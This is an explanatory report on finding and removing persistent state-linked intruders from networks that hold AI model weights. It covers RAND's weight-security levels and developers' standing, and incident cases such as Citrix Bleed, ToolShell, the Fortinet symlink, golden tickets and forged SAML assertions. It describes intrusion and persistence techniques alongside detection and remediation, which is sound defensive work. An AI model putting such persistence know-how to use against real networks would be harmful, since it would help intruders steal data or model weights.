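# Detecting and removing persistent intruders from networks that hold AI model weights

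## Persistent access and what is at stake with model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer, which makes them an obvious target for state-linked intruders, meaning hacking groups that work for a government or with its backing. These groups usually want to stay in a network once they have entered it, and the means they use to stay can keep working after the flaw that let them in is repaired. Finding and removing them is part of incident response, the work an organisation does after a break-in to its systems. There are few public accounts of intrusions at AI developers, so most of what defenders know comes from governments, telecoms companies and cloud providers.

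### Where the weights are

A company that trains frontier models (those at or beyond the best of their time) has weights in several places at once. During training, the weights are on a training cluster, a large group of specialised processors that work on one job. The job saves its state to storage at intervals so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of computing. Each saved state, called a checkpoint, is a working but unfinished copy of the model. After training, engineers load the final weights onto inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests. A widely used model runs on many of these servers, often in more than one data centre. An intruder who cannot get into the cluster can still try the storage or the servers.

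Other parts of the network don't hold the weights but can give an intruder access to them. The build system turns engineers' code into the software that runs on the cluster and the servers, so anyone who can alter its output can run their own code on the machines that hold the weights. Staff accounts have the permissions of the people who train, test and serve the model. The control plane is the administrative layer that creates and changes machines, accounts and clusters, and grants access to them. An intruder with enough rights there can create an account, or start a machine attached to the storage that holds the weights, and each step will look like ordinary administration.

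RAND (2024), the US research organisation whose scale is now the usual standard for weight security, explained why it focused on the weights rather than a developer's other assets. A model's architecture, the structure that the weights fill in, is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and many staff need to know it. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Most staff who use the weights also don't need to read them in full, because a researcher can get the model's answers through an interface that never releases the file. However, customers expect the model to be online at all times, which limits how far a developer can isolate the servers from the outside world.

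### The course of an intrusion

An intruder can enter a network by exploiting a vulnerability or by using a stolen credential. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do things they are not authorized to do, and a patch is the supplier's fix for it. A credential is a password, key, token or certificate that proves identity to a system. Patching does not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen credential, because the login does not exploit a flaw.

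Once inside, the intruder sets up persistence, meaning any arrangement that keeps or restores access after a reboot, a password change or a patch. One form is an implant, which is software or altered firmware (the code built into a device) that the intruder leaves in a system for later use. An implant usually needs a command channel, the connection over which the intruder sends instructions and collects results. Defenders look for this connection because it has to cross the network. An intruder can also persist without adding software, for example by creating an extra account with a plausible name. Patching the original flaw removes none of these. Exfiltration, the copying of data out of the network without permission, may happen within hours or many months later.

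Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. A small case from 2026 shows why defenders track it separately from their response time. In April, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key that let them query several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's disclosures, that model was reachable for roughly two weeks, while Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it. The contractors could query the model but did not access its weights. If the key had opened the weight storage, they could have copied the weights before Anthropic knew to respond.

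Security teams treat their response as a cycle. They prepare by keeping logs and verified copies of their systems. When they detect something odd, they analyse how far it reaches, contain it, remove it and restore normal service, then use what they have learned to prepare for the next incident. Containment limits what an intruder can reach without yet removing them. Eviction is a planned operation that removes every means of access the intruder has. It is hard because it must be complete. If a team deletes only four implants out of five, the intruder still has access and has been warned.

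A compromise assessment is a structured search for signs that an intruder is or was present. A developer may order one before any alarm, to learn whether its monitoring has missed something, and again after an eviction, to learn whether the eviction worked. With a persistent intruder, the stages of incident response overlap, because analysts keep finding new footholds while their colleagues are still dealing with the first.

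### Why a copied model is a different kind of loss

A company can usually make a stolen password or key useless by replacing or revoking it, but a developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model or switch it off. The filters, logs and account bans that restrain ordinary customers run on the developer's servers, so they do not restrain someone running the copy elsewhere.

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and knowledge of the architecture to run the model, and a capable engineer might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND estimated the running cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). It compared this with reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding data and research. Those models are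 now old and prices have changed, but training a model still costs far more than running it, and a state that steals the weights avoids that expense.

An intruder who has reached the storage that holds the weights may still need time to move terabytes without setting off an alarm, so discovering the intrusion a week earlier can prevent the theft. Eviction still matters after a theft is complete. A stolen model loses much of its value when its successor appears, but an intruder who still has access can take the successor too, along with each checkpoint on the way to it. For a state that wants to keep level with a leading developer, lasting access is therefore worth more than any single copy.

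Few losses of model weights are publicly known, and those are mainly leaks. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time had leaked irreversibly, and pointed to press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. These cases support the claim that nobody can take a model back once it is out. But a leak can happen without an intruder, so they provide almost no evidence about how a state-linked group would behave inside a developer's network. The short list also doesn't prove that thefts are rare. Copying leaves the original in place, so a victim may not notice the theft, and one that does may prefer not to disclose it.

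### RAND's five levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and matched each class with a security level. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs on a small budget, SL3 organised cybercrime and insiders, and SL5 the most capable and best-resourced states. RAND stressed that the classes are thresholds along a continuum, so a real group may fall between two of them.

The levels draw on a catalogue of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories that range from simple deception of staff to a military takeover of the site. RAND estimated how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each vector. For example, RAND (2024) said when it announced the study that an amateur might have a less than 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state might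 have a more than 80 per cent chance. The scores are rough averages of the opinions of 32 experts whom RAND interviewed, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The scores are good enough to rank dangers, but they are not measured success rates. RAND offered the levels as guidelines and did not suggest that anyone should enforce them.

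RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on 25 August, proposes 262 controls for reaching the middle level. They address 31 attack vectors that the paper rates as highly feasible, and are adapted from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers are meant to put them in place step by step over six to twelve months. The controls are still designed to stop criminals and insiders, so meeting all 262 would give a developer no grounds for thinking that it could keep out a determined state.

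Several of the preventive measures that RAND urged on developers in 2024 are just as useful to a team that suspects an intruder is already inside. Moving all copies of the weights onto a small number of monitored systems leaves the team fewer machines to search and, if necessary, rebuild. Reducing the number of people with access makes an unusual login easier to spot. Confidential computing keeps data in a protected hardware enclave even while a processor works on it, so an intruder who controls a machine does not automatically get the weights. Outside testers who simulate an attack can show whether the monitoring detects intruders. According to RAND, hardly any developer had these measures at the time, though all were feasible within a year.

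At the top of RAND's scale, the emphasis shifts to isolating the network that holds the weights. Isolation also helps detection, because a network with very few outside connections gives an intruder's command channel few routes and little ordinary traffic to hide in. RAND accepted that some of the highest level's requirements were not yet feasible.

### Where developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah, citing Reuters, noted that Reuters could not verify the report and that neither company had immediately replied. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies'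 security, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She added that defending against China would require security well above SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, wanted the government to compel the companies to do more.

Both companies answered in general terms. Anthropic said that it invests heavily in protecting its weights and that governments and companies need to work together. OpenAI called the security of its models a core priority and said that it has many layers of protection, some of which use AI, according to *OpenAI και Anthropic*, from the Greek outlet Newsit. Neither company claimed a higher level in the answers these outlets reported.

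Anthropic had conceded much of the point four months earlier. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers weight security in an appendix, which ai.rud.is summarises. The company designed its current protections against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It places sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with states that chain together previously unknown vulnerabilities, and maintains that no frontier developer meets that higher bar. Anthropic's current tier, ASL-3, is easily confused with RAND's SL3, but RAND's level covers insider threats, while Anthropic's excludes the sophisticated ones. That gap alone would fit a rating of "just below" SL3. Because Anthropic's admission is against its own interest, it is stronger evidence about Anthropic than the two unnamed sources. The public evidence about OpenAI is weaker.

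The appendix lists ten controls, some of which are directly relevant to persistence. Administrators of Anthropic's cloud systems must prove their identity again every hour, which shortens the useful life of a stolen session. Network rules reject privileged operations from unapproved locations. Binary allowlisting, which lets a machine run only approved programs, hinders an implant that arrives as a new program but not an intruder who uses the tools already there. Two people must approve access to the weights, and central monitoring looks for unusual behaviour. Anthropic has described the limit on outbound bandwidth as the control most specific to protecting weights. It restricts the flow of data out of the environments that hold them, so a very large file should be slow to leave. It is hard to judge from outside how well these controls work, because Anthropic redacted the caveats it attached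 to six of the ten, and the public version does not reveal which six.

The company expects the problem to get harder for three reasons. Its computing capacity keeps spreading to new providers whose security is uneven. It thinks AI is improving attackers' skills faster than defences mature. Other safety work also makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive, because developers are closing the legitimate ways of extracting a model's abilities with tighter customer checks and defences against training a rival model on its answers.

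Help from outside the company may matter more than reaching another level on the scale. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, concludes that AI developers face state threats that no single company can handle. It recommends that governments share classified intelligence about attackers with developers, so that security teams know what to look for. The experts also ranked incident-response playbooks for AI third among the most cost-effective projects, though not among the ten most important. They still list these playbooks as work to be done, which suggests that a developer with a state-linked intruder in its network would have to borrow most of its plan from other industries. Some of the people behind the agenda work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI developers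 and, as the paper discloses, could profit from several of the proposals, though playbooks are not the most obvious of these.

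## Why fixing a vulnerability does not remove an intruder

Patching a vulnerability stops new attackers from using it to get in, but an intruder who is already inside may no longer need it.

### Access as a set of routes

The September 2026 attacks on NetScaler, a Citrix appliance that staff use to log in to a company's network from outside, followed the usual order of events. According to Help Net Security's *Suspected state-sponsored hackers exploited NetScaler zero-day since early September (CVE-2026-88772)* (2026), the attackers used a zero-day, a flaw exploited before the supplier has a fix, to take full control of the appliance without a password. They then installed web shells, small scripts on a web server that run any commands sent to them, and sometimes disguised the traffic to these scripts as image requests. A tunnelling tool let them pass traffic through the appliance to machines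 inside the network. Citrix released its fix on 27 September, at least three weeks after the attacks began. Charles Carmakal, chief technology officer of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, warned that upgrading would not expel the attackers or deal with stolen credentials.

Patching a vulnerability closes only one of an intruder's possible routes into a network. Suppose someone enters through a flaw, copies the passwords stored on the device, installs a web shell and creates an administrator account. The patch fixes the flaw, but the passwords, web shell and account still give the intruder access. Each of these needs its own remedy, and the intruder loses access only when every route is closed.

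The defender has to close every route the intruder has into the network without having a list of them. Closing one route leaves the others working, and the intruder can use any that remain to replace those they have lost. If staff change the passwords while a web shell is still running, for example, the intruder may copy the new ones.

### Live sessions: Citrix Bleed

When a user logs in to a gateway, the gateway issues a session token, a piece of data that stands in for the password until the session ends. Citrix Bleed, a NetScaler flaw from 2023, let outsiders obtain these tokens and use them to take over users' sessions. Those users had already passed every login check, so a second factor such as a code on a phone gave no protection.

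Citrix published the patch on 10 October 2023 and, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, said it had seen no indication of an exploit in use at the time. Mandiant later traced exploitation back to late August. The patch stopped the leak of session tokens, but tokens that had already leaked stayed valid, and attackers kept breaking into organisations that had patched. Mandiant's *Citrix NetScaler ADC/Gateway* (2023), first issued a week after the patch, told administrators to end all active and persistent sessions on each appliance after upgrading it. Citrix later provided additional measures, according to Security Affairs' *Citrix provides additional measures to address Citrix Bleed*.

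A similar flaw, which security firms soon called Citrix Bleed 2, appeared in 2025. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2025-022* (2025) records that this time Citrix recommended ending two types of remote-desktop session once every appliance in a linked pair or cluster had the fixed software. Waiting for the whole cluster makes sense because an appliance without the fix could go on leaking new tokens. The security firm Arctic Wolf advised customers to end three further types of session, in line with the advice from 2023. In a post reported by SC Media, Carmakal recalled that many organisations had never ended their sessions after the first Citrix Bleed, and that attackers got in with tokens stolen before the patch.

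Ending sessions disrupts work only briefly, since users just have to log in again. Short sessions, such as the one-hour sessions of Anthropic's cloud administrators, limit the damage even before anyone ends them. But an intruder can create a new account within an hour, and that account will still exist after the session expires.

### Stolen signing keys: ToolShell

In July 2025 several groups attacked SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents inside an organisation, in a campaign known as ToolShell. The attacks affected only the copies that customers run on their own servers. Microsoft (2025) dated the first attempts to 7 July and identified two Chinese state groups among the attackers. One of them, Linen Typhoon, has concentrated on stealing intellectual property since 2012, which makes the case relevant to AI developers.

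The attackers installed a web shell that retrieved the server's machine keys. A SharePoint server uses these keys to protect data that it sends to a user's browser and later receives back, and it trusts data with a valid signature. Someone who has copied the keys can sign data of their own, and the server will accept it even after an administrator has installed the patch and deleted the web shell. (Keys that sign the logins of a whole company are more dangerous still, because a thief can use them to pose as any user.)

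Microsoft's regular July update only partly fixed the SharePoint flaws, so the company issued further updates for all supported versions within days. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) told customers that it was critical to replace the machine keys and restart the web server software after updating. In *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asked customers to replace the keys twice, before and after the update. The first replacement shuts out anyone who already has the keys, and the second is necessary because an attacker could steal the new keys before the update closes the flaw.

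New keys are of little use on a server that still has an implant. CISA warned that some of the malware in these attacks was hard to detect and could itself obtain machine keys, so it wanted administrators to inspect their systems by hand. CSA Singapore's *Remediation Guide for a Compromised SharePoint Environment related to CVE-2025-53770 and CVE-2025-53771* addresses this by having administrators first rebuild the server or restore it from a backup, then install the update, replace the keys and restart. Microsoft found that one group, which it calls Storm-2603, had also created scheduled tasks and tampered with web server components, and these would have kept working after administrators installed the update and replaced the keys.

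### Leftover files: the Fortinet symbolic link

Fortinet, which makes the FortiGate firewall, disclosed in April 2025 that an intruder had used three older flaws to leave a symbolic link on customers' devices. A symbolic link is a file that points to another place on the disk. The intruder put it in a folder of language files that the device serves without requiring a password. Anyone who knew the address could follow the link and read the device's files, including its full configuration.

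Patches for three flaws in FortiGate firewalls did not remove a symbolic link that an intruder had left on the devices, according to Mankowski's *Multiple FortiGate devices compromised with a persistent read-only access* (2025), written for the Austrian emergency response team CERT.at. Fortinet's security chief, Carl Windsor, explained in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit old FortiGate vulnerabilities, use symlink trick to retain limited access* (2025) that the intruder had changed only the part of the disk that holds user files, where the link escaped detection and could survive an update. The attacks may have begun in 2023, so an intruder may have been reading files on some patched firewalls for two years.

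The link was visible from the internet, so the affected devices could be counted. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems, first found about 14,000 and then 16,620, according to SC Media's *Toll of symlink backdoor-compromised Fortinet devices increases*. ONYPHE's *Symlink backdoor on Fortinet SSL-VPN devices* later put the total above 17,000. Cybersecurity Dive reported that nearly 7,000 of the devices were in Asia. These figures are best read as a minimum for the number of devices the intruder had entered, because the scans could find only links still present on devices that were still online.

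Fortinet released new versions of its software that delete the link. It also told customers to review the configuration of every device and treat it as potentially compromised, advice that Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre passed on. Deleting the link ends the intruder's read-only access, but the intruder already has any passwords in the configuration and may be able to use them to log in to other devices. CERT.at's *Threat actors use FortiCloud SSO bypass to collect LDAP connection passwords* (2026) describes a toolkit aimed at a later Fortinet flaw. It includes scripts that analyse stolen configurations, probably to find the passwords that connect a firewall to the company's staff directory.

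### Web shells: Microsoft Exchange and the FBI

In January and February 2021, hacking groups used several zero-days in Exchange, Microsoft's e-mail server software, to read mailboxes and install web shells. Microsoft announced the attacks on 2 March, and other groups then joined in. The patches closed the flaws, but a web shell already on a server could still work without the flaws, because it is an ordinary file that responds to web requests.

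Microsoft and other firms released tools for finding the shells, and owners removed them from thousands of computers, but hundreds remained at the end of March. The US Justice Department suggested that owners may have struggled with these because each had its own file name and location, so searching for a single name would not find them all.

In April a court allowed the FBI to remove the remaining shells of one early group from computers in the United States. The FBI copied each shell and then sent a command through it that made the server delete it. The FBI deliberately did not patch the servers or search for other malware that the intruders might have installed through the shells. Patching alone would not have removed the shells, but with the flaw still open, someone could have broken into the same server again the same day. The Justice Department was open about these limits and urged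 owners to finish the work. Its count of deleted shells is good evidence that the FBI closed one route into hundreds of servers, but it does not show that the intruders left any of the networks.

### When exploitation comes before the fix

Each of these four cases began before a patch existed or before the owner had installed it, which is now normal. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's figures for the average time between the release of a patch and the first exploitation of the flaw. The average was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024. Google estimates minus seven days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch. These averages can hide a wide spread, and they exclude flaws that nobody exploits. Still, a company that installs every patch on the day it is released can no longer assume that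 it did so before attackers exploited the flaw.

Few companies are that fast. In Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, the median time to patch fully was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before, as SecurityWeek reported. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list of those known to be under attack. Adding the Google and Verizon figures gives an exposure of roughly seven weeks, though they come from different data and one is a mean and the other a median. The number of newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation also rose, from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025 (Rapid7, 2026).

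Attackers who missed the zero-day stage start exploiting the vulnerability soon after it. In the NetScaler case, one firm's sensors recorded exploitation attempts within minutes of researchers publishing a working exploit, according to Help Net Security's *NetScaler zero-day exploitation escalates into mass attacks (CVE-2026-88771)* (2026). Two days after the patch was released, security researcher Kevin Beaumont estimated that fewer than 10 per cent of exposed machines had installed it.

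A device that was open to attack before its owner fixed it must be treated as possibly compromised. A vulnerability scan cannot show whether an intruder got in, because it checks only whether the flaw is present now, usually from the software version. A patched appliance will pass even if an intruder entered it before the patch. Tools that look for traces of an intruder are more useful, but they can also miss them. Citrix admitted that its detection script for the 2026 attacks "might fail to identify actual compromises". Beaumont pointed out, in Help Net Security's *Citrix NetScaler RCE zero-days exploited globally for weeks (CVE-2026-88771, CVE-2026-88772)* (2026), that the script depended on logs that many appliances had probably already overwritten. The attackers had also run commands to delete their traces.

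A patched device may still be vulnerable. In January 2026, administrators of FortiGate firewalls running a supposedly fixed version saw strangers log in and create accounts. One administrator wrote that Fortinet's developers had confirmed that the flaw persisted, according to Help Net Security's *Fully patched FortiGate firewalls are getting compromised via CVE-2025-59718?* (2026). In *Exploitation of Citrix NetScaler Zero-Day Hits Appliances Patched Days Earlier*, Kovacs (2026) reported October attacks that used a new flaw against NetScaler appliances with all the September fixes. When a team finds fresh activity on a patched device, it should check whether the intruder survived the patch or came in after it, because cleaning the device will not help for long if it can still be exploited.

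### Deciding which systems to treat as compromised

An obvious objection is that security teams don't have time to fully investigate and rebuild systems after every critical flaw. A large company has many exposed systems, and the median organisation in Verizon's study had 50 per cent more critical flaws to patch in 2025 than in the year before. Treating each one this way would leave the team no time for other work, including dealing with a serious intrusion.

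The objection is right about full investigations, but much of the necessary work takes less effort. For Citrix Bleed, Mandiant advised everyone to end all sessions and to consider, as a precaution, changing the credentials of people who used the appliance. Organisations that saw suspicious activity and allowed logins from the internet with only a password were to consider doing the same for more accounts. Mandiant advised rebuilding only those appliances on which someone had found a web shell or another backdoor. An AI developer can scale its response in the same way, but should also consider how close the system is to the model weights.

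A system's exposure time runs from the first known exploitation of the flaw until the system is patched. Counting from the public announcement would have missed about six weeks for Citrix Bleed. Exposure also depends on configuration, since one of the two September flaws in NetScaler worked only when a particular encryption setting was on. Teams should expect to recalculate exposure time, because investigators often discover earlier attacks.

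Signs of exploitation include logins with no record of a second factor and new accounts. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also lists a single session in use from several internet addresses. One convincing sign justifies a full investigation. The absence of signs is much weaker evidence, and how weak depends on the logs. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports a median dwell time of 122 days in espionage cases and an average of 393 days in cases involving one stealthy backdoor, Brickstorm. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days. For Citrix Bleed, Mandiant found no logs on the appliance that recorded the exploitation, so its investigators looked for odd logins on the systems behind the appliance.

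How close a device is to the weights depends on what someone with full control of it could reach or collect, which a network map shows only partly. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes intruders who used the built-in traffic-capture functions of network devices to collect passwords as they passed through. A gateway with no direct connection to the training cluster is therefore still close to the weights if the cluster's administrators log in through it. A document server that only the sales staff use may be several steps away.

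One way to combine these considerations is as follows.

| Situation | Response after patching |
|---|---|
| The flaw was not exploitable on this system, or the patch came before the first known attack | Keep the evidence for this, and check again if the date of the first attack changes |
| Exposed, no signs of exploitation, far from the weights | End all sessions, replace the keys and passwords on the device, look for added files and accounts |
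| Exposed, no signs of exploitation, close to the weights | Do all of the above, save a copy of the device for analysis, rebuild it from a known-good image (a verified copy of the system), and check the systems it connects to |
| Any convincing sign of exploitation | Treat it as an intrusion into the whole network, and find the other routes before removing this one, unless the weights are in immediate danger |

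The third row adds the most work, because it requires rebuilding devices without proof of an intruder. This is still reasonable for an AI developer, since rebuilding a gateway takes limited work and nobody can undo the theft of a model. A developer that has followed RAND's advice to keep the weights on few systems will also have fewer devices in this group. Services that a cloud provider runs need separate treatment. Neither the SharePoint attacks nor Citrix Bleed affected the versions that Microsoft and Citrix host themselves, but a customer of a hosted service usually cannot inspect the machines and has to rely on the provider's investigation.

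Rebuilding a device can also bring the intruder back. If administrators restore its settings from a backup made after the break-in, they may restore the intruder's changes too, so Mandiant told them to check the backup for backdoors first.

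## Stolen accounts, keys and tokens

Rebuilding a device does not cancel the credentials that an intruder copied from it, and an intruder with enough credentials needs no implant. They log in as an employee or as one of the company's own programs, so a malware scanner has nothing to find and their logins look normal in the logs. Changing everyone's password often fails to keep them out, because many systems check the password only at login and then rely on a ticket, token or key that can stay valid after the password changes.

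### Forged tickets in Windows domains

Many organisations group their Windows computers into a domain, whose machines share a directory of accounts called Active Directory. Servers called domain controllers hold the directory and check logins using the Kerberos protocol. A user who logs in receives a ticket-granting ticket, which their computer uses to get tickets for particular services, such as a file server. The domain controller encrypts each ticket-granting ticket with a hash, or scrambled form, of the password of a built-in account named KRBTGT. Nobody logs in with this account, but the security of the whole domain depends on its password.

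An intruder who copies the KRBTGT hash can forge ticket-granting tickets, known as golden tickets, in the name of any user. Resetting the impersonated user's password does not invalidate a golden ticket, because the ticket depends on KRBTGT's password (CERT-EU, 2014).

The best sign of a golden ticket is a missing log entry. A normal login creates one event when the user requests a ticket-granting ticket (Windows event 4768) and another when the user exchanges it for a service ticket (4769). A forger makes the first ticket elsewhere, so only the second event appears, according to the guide *Detecting and Mitigating Microsoft Active Directory Compromises*. The team needs logs from every domain controller, because a gap in collection looks the same as a forgery. Some forged tickets also have odd contents, such as a lifetime of ten years, which one popular forging tool sets, instead of the default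 ten hours. But a careful intruder copies the normal values, so the guide advises resetting KRBTGT even when a team only suspects that the domain is compromised.

Administrators have to reset the KRBTGT password twice because domain controllers store the two most recent passwords, so that a change does not interrupt everyone's work. After one reset, the stolen password is the older of the two, and golden tickets still work. The second reset removes it. Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* requires a wait of ten hours between the resets, which matches the default life of a ticket, or longer if an administrator has extended that life. The wait is also needed because the first new password has to reach every domain controller before the second reset begins, according to CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice*.

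The ten-hour wait mostly protects ordinary users. Microsoft staff conceded in an online answer to customers that it reduces disruption but may not improve security. Golden tickets remain valid throughout the wait. A developer that fears someone is copying its weights could reasonably cut the wait to the time the domain controllers need to synchronise, and accept that some staff and services will lose their connections.

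Even resetting the KRBTGT password twice achieves little if the intruder still controls a domain controller and can copy the new hash. Microsoft has warned that resetting KRBTGT alone will probably not keep out an attacker who has already succeeded once. The intruder usually has other secrets from the same directory. With one computer's password hash, they can forge tickets for that machine without contacting a domain controller, so only the machine's own log can reveal the forgery. Computers are supposed to change their passwords every 30 days, but the directory does not enforce this, and an intruder who blocks the change can keep using the old password indefinitely. A stolen key from the domain's certificate authority, the server that issues digital certificates, lets them forge certificates that work until someone revokes them. One backup key, which decrypts secrets that users have saved,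 cannot be changed, and Microsoft's only supported remedy is to build a new domain and move everyone into it.

An AI developer that relies on Linux machines and cloud logins may have no KRBTGT account, but its login system will still use some key to sign proof of users' identities. Anyone who copies that key can impersonate users in much the same way.

### Forged sign-in assertions and SolarWinds

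Companies often let staff use their ordinary work login for outside cloud services. The company's identity provider checks the user and then signs a message, called an assertion, stating who they are. Most assertions follow the SAML standard. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, described cases in which intruders stole the signing keys and could then impersonate any user of the system. Changing users' passwords does not stop this, because the cloud service relies on the assertion instead of a password. Requiring a second factor may not stop it either, because an assertion can state that the user has already passed that check, and many cloud services accept this.

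The best-known case began with Orion, network-monitoring software from the US firm SolarWinds. Intruders added malicious code to several versions of it and used some of them to enter US government agencies and private companies. CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) notes that the US government attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, in April 2021. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) describes how the intruders bypassed multi-factor login and moved into Microsoft's cloud by compromising the federated login system, which links a company's own accounts to the cloud. MITRE's *Forge Web Credentials* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, records that they created tokens with compromised signing certificates.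 The signing key still worked after a victim deleted Orion, even though that closed the original entrance.

To find forged assertions, a team compares cloud login logs with the identity provider's logs. Microsoft's identity provider software, AD FS, records an event each time it issues a token, so a cloud login with no matching event suggests a forgery. Exporting the signing key also creates an event, which gives the team its earliest chance to notice the attack. But an intruder with administrator rights in the cloud can avoid the export by adding their own certificate to those the cloud trusts, a variation that the NSA described and Schneier quoted in *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)*. Okta's *SAML Certificate Security* (2020) therefore repeated the NSA's advice to look for unexpected trust relationships.

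Removing this access requires deleting every unexplained trust relationship and replacing the identity provider's certificates. *Detecting and Mitigating Microsoft Active Directory Compromises* recommends replacing both the signing and encryption certificates twice in rapid succession, which invalidates all existing tokens. A team used to the KRBTGT procedure might wait ten hours between replacements out of habit, which would prolong the intruder's access.

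### Applications, devices and long-lived keys

The SolarWinds intruders could also keep their access without forgery. An application in a company's cloud has its own identity, which Microsoft calls a service principal, and proves it with its own secret. Anyone with an administrator's account, including an intruder, can add a second secret to an existing application. The NSA advisory describes intruders doing this to reach other cloud resources. CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* calls the resulting access difficult to detect.

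Resetting every employee's password does not lock out an intruder who has added a secret to an application, because the secret works without any of those passwords. The list of applications may also look normal, because the application was already there. Teams need to compare each application's secrets and permissions with what its owner approved, and check the cloud's audit log for the date of any addition. CISA released Sparrow, a tool that helps find such changes. To remove the intruder, the team deletes the added secrets, withdraws permissions the application does not need, and cancels the tokens it has already obtained.

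Other credentials persist in similar ways. A refresh token lets an app renew a user's access without another login. A cloud access key identifies a person or program to a cloud provider. An SSH key opens a command line on a remote server, usually one running Linux. A cluster service token identifies a program to Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines.

| What the intruder holds | Why a password reset fails | What reveals it | What removes it |
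|---|---|---|---|
| A phone or other device enrolled on a staff account | The intruder may be able to recover the account with the device | An enrolment that the account's owner does not recognise | Unenrol the device, then end all sessions |
| A refresh token | Some services accept it even after the password changes | Use from an unfamiliar app or address | Revoke all of the user's tokens |
| A cloud access key | The cloud provider checks only the key | Unusual operations or locations in the audit log, or a key without an owner | Delete the key and end any temporary sessions it created |
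| An SSH key | The server checks the key against a list of accepted keys | An entry on that list that belongs to no current person or program | Delete the entry on every server |
| A cluster service token | It belongs to a program, which has no password | Requests from outside the cluster, or for secrets the program never needs | Replace the token and check what the program's account may do |

In its eviction guidance, CISA advises teams to unenrol any login device they can't account for and secure privileged accounts before revoking all tokens for Microsoft's cloud. If the team revoked the tokens first, an intruder whose device was still enrolled could log in again and get new ones. CISA also advises replacing the secrets that generate login codes for remote access, because anyone who has copied them can produce the same codes as the employee.

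### Storm-0558 and the stolen Microsoft key

A cloud provider can also lose a signing key, and its customers' own precautions then offer little protection. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government, used a Microsoft signing key to read e-mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. Its targets included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that interviewed 20 organisations. Much of its information about Microsoft's internal workings comes from Microsoft's own briefings.

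Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. Microsoft meant to retire it in March 2021, but staff replaced these keys by hand, and the company stopped replacing them after one replacement contributed to a major outage that year. No alert warned anyone that an old key was still active. The key should have worked only for consumer e-mail, but a flaw in the software that checked tokens made it work for business and government mailboxes too. The key and the flaw together let the group open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted e-mail service.

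The State Department, a Microsoft customer, was the first to notice the intrusion. It paid for a premium licence that included a log of every access to its mailboxes, and its analysts had written an alert, "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared the applications opening mailboxes with the usual ones. The alert went off several times on 16 June 2023. It had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the analysts investigated and called Microsoft the same day. The log was not enough by itself, because detection also depended on rules based on three years of experience with odd mailbox access. The Board heard that few organisations examined this log in any detail.

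Victims without the licence had no such record. Microsoft switched on the extra logging for the Commerce Department after telling it about the intrusion, but had no extra logs from before then. Microsoft first dated the theft of Commerce's data to 21 June, but audit logs it supplied later showed that the first access was on 6 June.

Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen ordinary credentials or compromised a device, and took ten days to recognise the forged tokens. It then disabled the key. (The Board's dates conflict, because they put the disabling on 24 June and the discovery of the key's misuse on 26 June.) The group almost immediately turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, which is good evidence that the forged tokens had stopped working. Because Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with the key, every token it had signed recently had to come from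 the intruder, which helped Microsoft identify the victims.

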